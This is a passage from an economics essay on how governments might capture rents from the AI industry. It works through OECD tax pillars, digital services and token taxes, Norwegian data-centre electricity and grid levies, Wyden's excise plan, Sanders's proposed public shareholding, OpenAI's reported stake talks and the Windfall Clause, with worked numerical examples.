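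The United States is in a different position because many of the owners live there. It can tax their share of the rent through ordinary taxes on dividends and capital gains. Its main worry is that the companies or their owners will leave.

### A resource-taxing government looks abroad

Norway's finance minister, Vedum, accepted the limits of the resource-rent model in January 2025. In *Tax lessons for governments from Henry George* (Vedum, 2025), he praised George's argument that everyone should benefit when a new railway makes land more valuable, and described how Norway had applied the idea to hydropower and oil, and more recently to fish farming and onshore wind. But he wrote that neither George's single tax nor other traditional approaches would solve the problem of taxing the "super-profits" of large technology and drug companies, whose assets are mobile. He saw international tax co-operation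 as the only way to do that.

Vedum's concession carries some weight because he had every reason to claim more for the Norwegian model. He also based the public's claim on infrastructure rather than on ownership of what a technology company uses, saying that states which provide the infrastructure a company needs should share in its profits. Norway has that sort of claim on almost any company that does business there, because it provides roads, courts and power lines.

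He put his hopes in two agreements negotiated through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The first, known as Pillar One, would let a country tax part of a company's profit because the company has customers there, even if it has no office in the country. It would apply to groups with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10 percent. A quarter of the profit above that margin would be shared among the countries where the group makes its sales.

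For example, a group with revenue of €100 billion and profit of €30 billion has €20 billion of what the OECD calls residual profit, and €5 billion of that would be reallocated. A country with 4 percent of the sales could tax €200 million of profit. At a corporate tax rate of 25 percent, it would collect €50 million.

Residual profit is only a rough substitute for rent, because the plan measures the normal return as a share of sales rather than of the money invested. A data centre company that needs $5 of equipment for each dollar of annual sales could have a margin of 40 percent and still earn only 8 percent on its investment. A chip designer with few factories could earn a large rent on a much lower margin. Ignoring various adjustments, the plan would reallocate about $16 billion of Nvidia's profit from its latest reported quarter, but nothing from Anthropic, which made an operating loss.

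The plan has not taken effect. *Taxing Tech Rents* reports that the treaty had not opened for signature in January 2025, and countries have not concluded the deal since. The treaty cannot enter into force without the United States, where a large share of the affected companies are based. Eleven days after Vedum's article appeared, President Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States.

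The second agreement, a minimum tax of 15 percent on large groups, is in force. If a group pays less than 15 percent on its profit in some country, that country or another one collects the difference. Vedum counted more than 50 jurisdictions that had adopted the tax. Norway's version is an act of January 2024, according to Regfollower.

The minimum tax makes profit shifting less attractive but does not bring the profit back. In the British example, it would take 8.70 of the affiliate's 58. The group would then pay 9.70 in total instead of 30, so charging the fee would still save it about 20. Britain would still collect only 1, because the affiliate's country has the first chance to charge the extra tax.

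The minimum tax has also weakened where AI is concerned. On January 5, 2026, the countries involved agreed on a "side-by-side" package that exempts groups with American parents from the rules that let other countries top up those groups' tax. A country can still charge 15 percent on profit reported within its borders. Bloomberg Tax's *Norway Proposes Fresh Global Minimum Tax Simplifications* (2026) describes Norway's plan to adopt the package, which its finance ministry presented mostly as a simplification.

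### Taxing profit where the customers are

Countries could also change the cash-flow tax itself. A destination-based version taxes sales to domestic customers, exempts exports and gives no deduction for imports. The size of the licence fee the British subsidiary pays would then not affect its tax, because a licence from abroad is an import and can't be deducted.

This also deals with the cost of training, provided that other countries have the same tax. The group deducts that cost in the country where the training takes place. Suppose the group makes half of its worldwide sales of 1,000 in the United States, does all its training there, and has running costs wherever its customers are. The American tax base is then 500 of sales less 200 of running costs and 300 of training, which is zero. Other countries have a combined base of 300 and collect 150 at a rate of 50 percent. That is half the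 worldwide rent of 300, the share that a cash-flow tax at that rate is meant to collect.

But the country where the model was developed collects nothing on export earnings. An American government might refuse to give tax relief for research when other countries would tax the resulting exports. If countries set different rates, the tax also stops being neutral, because a multinational group may deduct training costs at 20 percent and pay 50 percent on the resulting sales.

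The United States came close to adopting such a tax in 2017, on its own and for all industries. *Taxing Tech Rents* attributes its defeat to lobbying by importers, who would have lost the deduction for goods bought abroad. This may be the best design for AI in theory, but no country backs it.

### Digital services taxes

Countries that did not want to wait for Pillar One introduced digital services taxes on the revenue that large digital companies earn from local users. The rates are 2 percent in Britain, 3 percent in France, 5 percent in Austria and 7.5 percent in Turkey. Spain, Italy and India have also introduced them. Part of the motive was a 2018 European Commission estimate that digital businesses paid an effective tax rate of 9.5 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for traditional companies.

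Revenue is easier to locate than profit, because a licence fee does not reduce it. The British tax raised £358 million in its first year, 30 percent more than the tax authority had forecast, and £808 million in 2024–25. Five business groups paid 90 percent of the first year's total. France expected €400 million from the first year of its tax and collected €277 million. These sums are useful but small. The British tax brings in less than 0.1 percent of government revenue.

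Some economists defend the tax as a charge on rent. *Taxing Tech Rents* cites Cui and Hashimzade, who compared it in 2019 with the royalties that countries charge on natural resources. How well the comparison works depends on what it costs the company to serve one more customer. Let p be the price, q the quantity sold, c the cost of each unit and t the tax on revenue. The company's profit after tax is

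(1 − t)·p·q − c·q = (1 − t)·[p·q − (c/(1 − t))·q].

The factor outside the brackets reduces profit by the same proportion whatever the company does, so it doesn't affect the price. The term inside the brackets leads the company to set its price as if its unit cost had risen from c to c/(1 − t). If c is zero, the price doesn't change and the company bears the whole tax, much as it would under a tax on rent. If c is $10 and the tax is 3 percent, it sets its price as if the cost were $10.31.

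Showing a search page to one more person costs very little. An AI model uses computing power every time it answers a long question, and an agent that works for hours uses a great deal. A revenue tax ignores these costs, so it suits AI developers less well than it suits the search engines and social networks that governments designed it for.

Amazon's marketplace, where other companies sell goods for a fee, provides the best evidence on who pays. Amazon announced it would raise British sellers' fees by 2 percent from September 2020 to cover the new tax, and it had already raised fees by 3 percent in France. Google added a 2 percent surcharge to advertisers' bills in Britain. *Taxing Tech Rents* quotes a 2025 study by Muddasani and Langenmayr, which found that on average Amazon raised its fees by about half the amount of the tax. Sellers largely passed the increase on to consumers.

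Muddasani and Langenmayr conclude that large digital companies bear only a small part of the burden. That seems a little strong, since Amazon presumably paid half the tax out of its own margin, unless it recovered the money in some way that doesn't show up in its fees. But the tax was meant to fall on Amazon's owners, and shoppers bore the other half, so it works poorly as a rent tax.

Governments cannot easily forbid companies to pass the tax on to customers. Maryland introduced a tax on digital advertising in 2021 and barred companies from listing it as a separate charge on customers' bills. In August 2025 a federal appeals court struck down that ban as a restriction on free speech. The tax has raised roughly $90–120 million a year, against a projection of about $250 million. Courts are still considering whether the tax itself is legal.

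The other difficulty is pressure from the United States. Canada withdrew its tax within three days of an ultimatum from President Trump in June 2025. Two attempts to raise the French rate have failed, and in June 2026 the American government again threatened 100 percent tariffs against any country with such a tax. For a country that sells a lot to the United States, those tariffs could easily cost more than the tax brings in. The British tax has survived so far, perhaps because it is small.

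A similar levy on AI developers would also fall on companies that make no profit. According to Wossnig, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of models. On Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, that would have been $510 million, nearly doubling the company's operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic could probably have raised its prices to cover some of this, but its customers would then have paid that part of the levy.

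### Taxes on tokens and computing power

Several American proposals would tax AI use by the token. Wossnig lists a federal charge per token proposed by the investor Mark Cuban and a "Token Tax" proposed by Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, who would spend the money on retraining workers. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposes a 10 percent surcharge on token prices, with the revenue set aside for people who lose their jobs.

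Businesses buy most tokens from other businesses, and economists have long objected to taxing such inputs. Suppose a law firm can review a contract with AI for $20, or with older software and more staff time for $21. A 10 percent tax on the AI raises its cost to $22, so the firm uses the older method. The state collects nothing, and the review uses $1 more of labour and equipment than necessary. If the state instead taxes the client's payment at 10 percent, whichever method the firm uses, AI remains cheaper and the state collects revenue.

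Input taxes also accumulate. If a software company pays tax on its tokens and sells its product to a bank that also pays tax on tokens, the bank's customers pay both taxes. A value-added tax avoids this by refunding businesses for the tax on their purchases, so only final consumers pay. Charging it on a personal chatbot subscription is no less efficient than charging it on a haircut. For this reason Brookings, the American research institute, leans towards taxing AI through a value-added tax and exempting sales between businesses.

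In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government should not tax transactions between businesses even when it badly needs revenue, but their proof assumes that no pure profit goes untaxed. If the rent from AI moves abroad untaxed, that assumption fails. A tax on tokens might then be justified, despite its drawbacks, as an indirect way of reaching the rent. This is probably supporters' best theoretical answer, though it applies better to countries that import AI than to the United States, where most of the proposals come from.

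Supporters more often argue that the tax system already favours machines. In rich countries, taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone. Suppose a worker costs an employer $30 an hour, of which $10 is tax, and AI can do the same work for $25. The employer chooses AI. But if the worker would accept $20 an hour, employing the worker would cost society less, and the employer chooses AI only because of the tax. A tax of more than $5 an hour on the AI would make the worker cheaper for the employer too.

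Cutting the tax on the worker would correct it too, without taxing AI for the many tasks nobody did before. But it would also reduce government revenue, and lost payroll tax is what supporters are worried about. A token tax applies equally to an AI system that replaces a clerk and one that helps a clerk work faster, so discouraging the first will sometimes discourage the second.

Dave Friedman's reply to Cuban focuses on the problems with charging by the token. Each provider decides how to divide text into tokens, so it can reduce the token count without changing the work done. Prices per token also fall very fast. A charge of $1 per million tokens is 10 percent of a $10 price, but if the price falls 200-fold, to 5 cents, the charge is 20 times the price. Weinberg's percentage surcharge avoids both problems because it is based on the amount paid.

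Friedman's last objection is that an American tax on American providers amounts to a subsidy for foreign ones, and Palmer Luckey, a defence entrepreneur, says it would make foreign models more attractive. They are right about a tax on the provider. A tax on the customer's purchase treats American and foreign providers the same, if the state can collect it from a company with no office in the country. Neither tax covers a business that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, because it buys no tokens. A tax on computing power would cover that business, but only while the computers stay in the country.

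### Power, grid connections and sites

Governments can more easily tax things that cannot be moved abroad. Norway's abundant hydropower and cool climate have attracted data centres. *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament* (2026), by the law firm Schjødt, reports a projection that their electricity use will rise from 2 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year to between 8 and 10 by 2030. Foreign companies own more than 90 percent of the capacity, according to NHH's *Foreign companies dominate data centre capacity* (2026). Seglsten (2026) found in *Dette betalte datasenterselskapene i skatt* that fewer than half of the operators paid any corporate tax in 2024, and that some of the largest contributions came from companies that mine cryptocurrency. The operators that paid none did not necessarily shift profits abroad, since a new data centre has large costs to deduct.

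Data centres use a great deal of a resource that Norwegians regard as their own, but they don't necessarily earn the rent from it. Their heavy use helps explain why the call for a Norwegian resource rent tax on them sounds natural.

Suppose a hydropower station produces electricity for 15 øre a kilowatt-hour, including a normal return, and sells it for 50 øre (there are 100 øre in a krone). The power producer gets the 35 øre difference as rent. Buyers who pay 50 øre get none of it, whether they are data centres, smelters or households. If new data centres push the price up to 60 øre, the producer's rent rises to 45 øre.

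Norway already taxes this rent, at an effective rate of 45 percent for hydropower. Norway extended the principle to onshore wind, at 25 percent, after the Government's *Prop. 2 LS (2023–2024)*. Public bodies also own about nine tenths of the country's hydropower, so much of the remaining rent reaches them as dividends. A data centre that deducts the market price of its electricity has no power rent left to tax, so a resource rent tax on it would either collect nothing or fall on something other than the rent from the waterfall.

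One exception is a data centre that signed a long contract at 30 øre before the price rose to 50 øre, and so receives 20 øre of the producer's rent. Norway could tax the producer as if it had sold at the market price, though that would be hard on a producer that had signed in good faith.

The other exception is the grid connection, which is probably the better target. In February 2026, Grøthe, Gram and Pollestad noted in their proposal *Representantforslag 105 S (2025–2026)* that data centre operators accounted for about half of the projects waiting for power. When the grid is full and companies get capacity by queueing, a connection is worth more than it costs. The holder keeps the difference, much as salmon farmers did when the state gave away permits. Power producers don't earn this rent. The state could collect it by auctioning connections or charging an annual fee, at least until the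 grid companies build enough capacity for everyone.

Even then, a country can take only what its site is worth above the next best one. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. If each kilowatt-hour costs the operator 10 øre less in Norway than in Finland, the Norwegian site is worth about 88 million kroner more a year. The operator would stay in Norway if the annual charge were 80 million, but would take its next project to Finland if it were 100 million.

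The limit changes when neighbouring countries change their taxes. Ashish (2026) reports in *Finland Removes Data Center Power Tax Breaks* that Finland planned to raise its electricity tax for data centres from about 0.06 US cents a kilowatt-hour to about 2.5 cents from July 2026. At roughly ten kroner to the dollar, that would let Norway charge another 24 øre a kilowatt-hour before an operator preferred Finland. Countries that compete for data centres could gain a good deal by raising their taxes together. This is Vedum's argument for co-operation on a smaller scale.

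### The Storting's debate on electricity tax

The Norwegian parliament, the Storting, has mostly debated a simpler levy. Grøthe, Gram and Pollestad, from the same Centre Party as Vedum, asked the government to study a higher electricity tax for data centres. They argued that electricity had become scarce and that data centres might crowd out other industry, and they doubted that the benefits to the community matched the power consumed. They pointed out that the tax already had different rates for different users.

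Jens Stoltenberg, who had succeeded Vedum as finance minister, advised against a higher electricity tax on data centres in a letter published as *Dokument 8:105 S (2025-2026)* (2026). Data centres pay the ordinary rate of 7.13 øre per kilowatt-hour. Large ones paid less from 2016 until 2023 because an earlier government wanted to attract them. Stoltenberg wrote that taxes meant to correct a market should address a market failure, and that his ministry knew of none that justified a higher rate for this industry. He added that the definition of a data centre was unclear and that unequal treatment might break European state aid rules.

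The point about market failure is sound but limited. *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026) finds that existing electricity users are likely to be worse off in the short run when data centres arrive. But power producers largely gain what those users lose through higher prices, and in Norway the producers are mostly publicly owned. There is a clearer market failure when the grid must expand for a data centre and other customers share the bill. A levy on rent needs no market failure to justify it, because it can raise money without changing what anyone does. An electricity tax can't do this, because it applies to every kilowatt-hour whether or not the user earns a rent.

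In March a majority of the finance committee sided with Stoltenberg. Stortinget's *Innst. 183 S (2025–2026)* (2026) records the majority's view that a special rate could create uncertainty and distort competition, and that regulation was a better way to deal with pressure on the grid. Only the Centre Party, the Socialist Left and the Red Party wanted the study. The Greens thought it inconsistent to single out data centres while the oil and gas industry paid much lower effective taxes on its energy use.

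Opinion changed during the autumn. A report from the Norwegian Board of Technology, which advises parliament, concluded that data centres took a large share of the available power and left little value in the places that hosted them (Bredin and Løndal, *Ny rapport*, 2026). In October the Centre Party called for a halt to new data centres and a fourfold increase in the tax (Digi.no, *Senterpartiet vil stanse nye datasentre og firedoble avgift*, 2026). The next month the government said it intended to require licences (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, press release, 2026). The Red Party then used the budget negotiations to obtain the assessment that the committee had refused, which the government must present by the 2028 budget (Digi.no, *Vil utrede høyere elavgift for datasentre*, 2026).

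On December 3, five parties with 140 of the 169 seats agreed on a broader settlement. The settlement, described in *Datasenter-forlik på Stortinget* (Sævold, 2026), asks the government to study how large new users can pay more of the grid costs they cause, and how data centres can build, finance or free up the power they need. It also proposes that companies pay a fee to reserve large amounts of grid capacity, and lose the fee if they never build their projects. The parties want the fee in place by January 2028. It is mainly a way to clear speculative projects out of the queue, but it would also take some of the rent from people who reserve a connection in the hope of selling it.

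None of this would raise much by the standards of the AI industry. At the ordinary rate, the tax raises about 143 million kroner a year on 2 terawatt-hours. If data centres used 10 terawatt-hours and the rate were four times as high, it would raise 2.9 billion kroner, or about $290 million. Anthropic took in that much revenue every day and a half in the third quarter.

### Wyden's excise tax

Senator Wyden's August 2026 plan would raise more, because it taxes a data centre's revenue and not just its electricity. It would apply to data centres used mainly for AI computing. According to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers*, the tax would cover those that very large operators own, run or rent, and those that the largest customers, such as Amazon and Meta, pay to use. Wyden would also end tax incentives for building data centres, and he wants to spend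 the proceeds of the tax on helping displaced workers and affected communities.

For all but the largest companies, the plan exempts the share of a data centre's assets built before 2024. That makes sense if the aim is to slow construction, but less sense as a way of collecting rent, because the older sites obtained grid connections before the rush. A tax on new sites can also affect whether they get built, whereas the older sites already exist. But investors who see the state tax finished projects may expect it to do so again.

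The plan even covers data centres in space, which several companies have proposed. If an operator claimed that a satellite was not an American asset, its American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments. Collecting the tax through customers makes sense because they are in the United States wherever the satellite is. The same rule could apply to a data centre in Canada.

A levy on data centres still falls on the layer of the industry where competition is most likely to push returns down to normal. A chip maker that earns the rent has already collected it in the price of its chips, and a model developer that earns it pays the data centre's bill as only one of its costs.

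A rough calculation suggests that little of the AI surplus comes from location. Suppose a 100-megawatt AI data centre costs $4 billion, mostly for chips, and that depreciation and a normal return come to $1 billion a year. Electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour adds $44 million a year. A site that halved the electricity bill would save the operator about 2 percent of its yearly costs. A site that is ready two years before any other could be worth much more, because chips lose value while they sit unused, but that advantage lasts only until the grid can supply other sites.

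The same limit applies if a country asks for payment in computing power instead of money. Under the Norwegian settlement, the government is asked to consider whether data centres could set aside part of their capacity for national purposes. If cheap electricity is the only reason to build in Norway, an operator with these costs could give up about 2 percent of its capacity before it would be better off elsewhere.

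## Taking a public shareholding or a pledge instead of a tax

A state that owns shares in an AI company does not have to measure the company's rent or estimate a normal return. Shareholders get whatever is left after the company has paid its staff, suppliers and lenders, so a state with half the shares gets half of any surplus. Owning shares also deals with part of the licence-fee problem. When a group moves profit from Britain to an affiliate in a tax haven, the British tax base shrinks, but shares in the parent company do not lose value because the parent still owns the affiliate. This is more useful to the United States, where most of the parent companies are, than to Britain, which has no easy way to demand shares in them.

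The state would still miss some of the surplus. Sought-after engineers would keep their part as pay, and a founder who also owned a supplier could have the AI company overpay that supplier. Like any outside shareholder, the state would have to watch for such deals.

### What the state pays for its shares

Whether a shareholding discourages investment depends on what the state pays for it. In the ten-venture example, investors spend 1,000, expect 1,500 a year later and require 1,200. If the state takes half the shares for nothing, investors still spend 1,000 but expect only 750, so they fund none of the ventures. The largest free stake that keeps the ventures worthwhile is 20 percent, which leaves investors the 1,200 they require and gives the state the whole rent of 300.

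If the state instead pays half the cost of the ventures for half the shares, it spends 500 at the start and receives 750 a year later, exactly as it does under a 50 percent cash-flow tax. Let s be the state's share, with I, R and k standing for the investment, the expected receipts and the required return, as before. With a free stake, the investors' gain above their required return is

(1 − s)·R − (1 + k)·I = [R − (1 + k)·I] − s·R.

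If the state pays its part of the cost, the gain is

(1 − s)·[R − (1 + k)·I].

That is also the gain under a cash-flow tax at rate s, so projects worth investing in remain so. A free stake gives the state a share of the receipts before investors have recovered any of their costs, so it works much like the royalty that closed the $45 coal mine.

The state also has to pay the original cost, not the market value. Just after the ventures start, when nobody knows which will succeed, other investors would pay 1,250 for all the shares, because receiving 1,500 one year later would give them their 20 percent return. If the state pays 625 for half the shares, it earns a normal return and collects no rent.

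| State's stake | State pays | State receives a year later | Investors' gain above their required return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, free | 0 | 750 | −450 |
| 20%, free | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 5%, free | 0 | 75 | 225 |
| 50%, bought at cost | 500 | 750 | 150 |
| 50%, bought at market value | 625 | 750 | 300 |

Even the 5 percent stake takes a quarter of the rent, because the rent is only a fifth of the receipts.

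Since 1985 the Norwegian state has taken stakes at cost in selected oil licences, paying its share of the investment and running costs and receiving the same share of the income. Oil companies accept this because they need the licence. An AI company needs no such licence, so a government that wants a stake has to agree a price with the founders. Britain is trying this with a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups, one of the examples in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). But founders will ask for the market value, and those with the best prospects can usually raise money elsewhere. A cash-flow tax gives the state the same share of every company, at cost, without negotiation.

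### Sanders's 50 percent stake

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on June 18, 2026. It would require each covered company to issue new shares to the Treasury for free until the Treasury held half of the company's shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a think tank opposed to the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100.

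The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, chips and other AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. This includes both Nvidia and OpenAI, so the public would share in the rent whichever layer of the American industry earned it. But a company would owe nothing until its receipts passed $200 million and then owe half its shares, which gives companies near the threshold a strong reason to stop growing. Companies such as Google would have 90 days to split their AI business from the rest, because a Google share today is a claim on search advertising as well as on AI.

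Sanders calls the tax one-time, and it can't change investments that have already been made. But new companies would have to give up the same 50 percent stake without payment when they reached the threshold, and investors would know this in advance. The bill also requires a matching transfer whenever a covered company issues more shares.

That last rule could badly discourage investment. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 after the first transfer, so the original owners and the Treasury each have $500. It sells new shares to build a data centre that costs $100 and will be worth $150. The new investors insist on shares worth the $100 they put in. The company is now worth $1,150, and the Treasury, which must again hold half, has $575. That leaves $475 for the original owners, who have lost $25 by approving an investment worth $50 more than it cost. They would break even only if the data centre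 were worth $200, twice its cost.

If the company borrowed the $100 or used its own profits, the owners and the Treasury would each gain $25. The bill would therefore have a fairly small effect on investment by profitable companies but would strongly discourage it at companies that depend on selling shares, as most young developers do. A company that paid its staff in stock would also have to issue twice as many shares to do so. Sanders could fix this by letting the Treasury's percentage fall when a company raised money, as any other shareholder's does. In the example, the owners and the Treasury would then each have $525.

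The Treasury would get half of each class of share, including any with extra votes that founders had kept. Half the votes is enough to block most decisions but not to force one through. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes Sanders as wanting the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no". A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from lists supplied by congressional leaders and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. The commission's aims would include worker welfare, public safety and environmental sustainability, and its directors could pursue them even at the expense of the other shareholders.

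The fund could pay out 5 percent of its average market value each year. Bernie Sanders's Senate office puts that value at $7 trillion, which would mean $350 billion a year. The fund could not sell shares to make these payments, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. But a company has to pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so private shareholders would receive another $350 billion. The $700 billion total is more than twice Nvidia's operating income at its latest quarterly rate, and many of the other companies make no profit. Sanders acknowledged the lack of profits but offered no other source for the payments.

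The $7 trillion figure is also probably too high. It is half of what the companies are worth now, when their directors are not free to put other aims ahead of profit. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) adds that investors would value the shares less if the new owner openly intended to slow the companies' business.

Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It was still a proposal when Cameron wrote about it in October. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

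### OpenAI's 5 percent and the White House

Sam Altman raised the idea of government stakes with the Trump administration in early 2025, according to a person quoted by ArcaMax. In June 2026 he asked to meet Sanders and told him that he, too, wanted the public to own part of the AI companies, but that he could not support 50 percent. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* that the two reached no agreement on Sanders's main points.

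In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI's 5 percent would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. A source told Axios that the talks were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

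A week later Altman said that reports of the offer contained "a lot of inaccuracies", but did not specify them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, 2026). Cameron also mentions a newspaper report that Altman had privately denied having such a plan. OpenAI has publicly supported a public wealth fund in general terms, but it is safer to treat the 5 percent as an idea that came up in talks than as an offer the government could accept.

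President Trump's position is even less definite. In June he told reporters that a public stake could become "a partnership with the American public", and his remarks surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details by July. In an interview that TIME (2026) published on October 1, he said of taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). No deal appears to have followed by early December.

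His model is Intel, the chip maker in which the government took a stake of about 10 percent in August 2025 in exchange for about $8.9 billion in grants, most of it already promised to the company. Trump nonetheless told Fortune (2026) that he had asked Intel's chief executive for the shares "for free" and regretted not asking for more. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July, though Axios notes that chip stocks rose generally. The profit doesn't show that the state is good at choosing companies, just as the winner's 1,500 doesn't show that the ten ventures were safe.

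Anthropic has not publicly offered shares. Sanders lists the company among the supporters of a wealth fund, and his summary of the bill cites its mention of "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". That phrase comes from a survey of possible policies, so he probably overstates the company's support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes could finance a basic income. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, through which individuals would own investments directly. The accounts would spread ownership without making the government a shareholder, but someone would still have to pay for the shares.

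### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns shares in an AI company gains when the company grows, but as a regulator it sometimes has to stop that growth. Axios calculates in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and a government would be reluctant to reduce the value of its stake. Prospect suggests that this reluctance may be the purpose of the 5 percent idea, and draws a comparison with Norway, which still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic. In Thomson Reuters' report, Tad DeHaven adds that the government buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them.

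The conflict of interest between owning a company and regulating it is a serious objection to public shareholding, but much of it applies to taxes too. If a safety rule costs a company $10 billion of profit, a state that owns half the company loses $5 billion, and so does a state that taxes its profits at 50 percent. Norway's interest in drilling comes largely from its 78 percent tax. Shareholding makes the conflict more visible, since a new rule can reduce the value of the public's shares within minutes. A state with directors on the board would also share responsibility for decisions that its regulators later had to judge.

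The same conflict arises over competition, because a state that owns half of every developer loses money when they undercut each other. The American Action Forum warns that government directors on rival boards would lead the companies to coordinate, even though the bill forbids the commission to use its votes for that. The Forum goes too far in calling common ownership generally illegal, because index funds hold shares in competing companies. But American law does restrict the same person from serving as a director of two competitors, and a commission that gave all its directors the same instructions would defeat much of that rule's purpose.

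### Political control

A president who can delay a company's products has leverage when asking for its shares. Reports of the 5 percent idea appeared while the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI got permission a week later. Nothing published shows that the shares influenced the decision, but a company waiting for such permission could hardly treat a request from the government as an ordinary business proposal. Rivals may also suspect that a company was favoured because it offered shares, even if it was not.

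Sanders tries to limit the president's influence. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, the president could dismiss them only for cause, and the commission would publish its votes. But the lists of candidates would come from the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, who often belong to the president's party. A simpler safeguard would be to give the public non-voting shares, which would earn the same dividends and leave the regulation of AI to regulators. Sanders would lose the veto he regards as essential, but Congress can stop a dangerous product by law without owning shares in its maker.

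Cameron argues that the government must choose between control and money, because technology companies pay small dividends and selling shares for cash gives up votes. This is true of a fast-growing developer but not of companies in general. Norway, for example, owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor and receives large dividends from it. Early dividends are harder for an AI developer, because cash it pays out now reduces what it can spend on its next model.

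### A fall in share prices

If the government's shares in AI companies halved in value, the fund would fall from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion and its payout from $350 billion to $175 billion, hurting anyone who relied on the payments. Sanders's office claims that the companies, not the federal government, would bear such losses, but that is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

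The Congressional Research Service describes American share prices as historically high and points to the canal, railway and dot-com booms, when investors put too much into technologies that later changed the economy. A crash would also reduce tax revenue, but a fund that owned only AI companies would add to the damage.

Because oil is a risky asset, Norway's fund invests the state's oil revenue in shares of thousands of foreign companies. A slump in the oil industry therefore doesn't ruin the fund. A fund that had to keep its AI shares couldn't spread its risk this way. A better design would let it sell a few percent of its holdings each year and buy other assets.

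A government has one good reason to keep some of the risk: AI shares could insure it against a fall in payroll tax revenue. If AI replaces a great many workers, that revenue will fall just as the shares are likely to be worth most. The shares would be poor insurance if the gains went to customers through lower prices, or to companies outside the fund, but a tax on AI profits would also raise little in those cases.

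### Legal limits on taking shares

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. Courts seldom treat an ordinary tax as a taking, which may be why Sanders calls the transfer an excise tax. But his bill requires companies to hand over specific property, their shares, rather than money. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers when it required them to hand over part of their crop, and a company could make the same argument about its shares. The Congressional Research Service thinks companies or their shareholders might challenge the law.

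If they won, the state would normally have to pay market value for its stake as just compensation. It would then earn only a normal return, which would defeat the purpose of the stake. A cash tax that companies could choose to pay in shares would probably be safer from this challenge, though other constitutional limits on taxing property might then apply.

Voluntary transfers avoid the question of whether the government is taking property, but they still need legislation. The government acquired its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip production, but Axios reports that a deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress. DeHaven argues that the fund to hold the shares would also need legislation, because a president can't create it by executive order.

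### The Windfall Clause

A company could also promise part of its future profits without giving the state any shares. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A company that signed the clause would commit to giving away a rising share of its profits if they ever became extremely large. The report sets the profit thresholds as percentages of world economic output, so that they keep up with inflation and growth.

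In its illustrative version, the company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of world output. It owes 1 percent of the part between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that. These are marginal rates, like income tax brackets, so crossing a threshold never leaves the company worse off. The table assumes world output of $120 trillion a year.

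| Annual profit | Share of world output | Company gives away | As a share of its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | $0 | 0% |
| $310 billion | 0.26% | $1.9 billion | 0.6% |
| $3 trillion | 2.5% | $371 billion | 12% |
| $20 trillion | 17% | $6.2 trillion | 31% |

The second row is roughly Nvidia's latest quarterly operating income, annualized, so at least one company may already earn enough to reach the first paying bracket. Its payment would be very small relative to its profits. The clause raises large sums only from profits higher than any company has ever earned, so it is a poor substitute for a tax unless profits reach that level.

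An early pledge costs investors little because the profits that would trigger it are unlikely and far off. Suppose investors in a young company see a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will earn $3 trillion in a particular year, 15 years from now. The expected payment for that year is $371 million, worth about $89 million today at a 10 percent discount rate. If the chance were one in four and the year only five years away, the present cost of the same pledge would be about $58 billion.

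If investors and the public assign the same odds to a windfall, a pledge with a low expected cost to investors also has a low expected value to the public. The case for the pledge is that the public would need the money most if one company earned a large share of everyone's income, while investors who were already trillions of dollars richer would miss it much less. A company might also sign out of self-interest, to gain goodwill with employees and governments or to make heavier regulation less likely.

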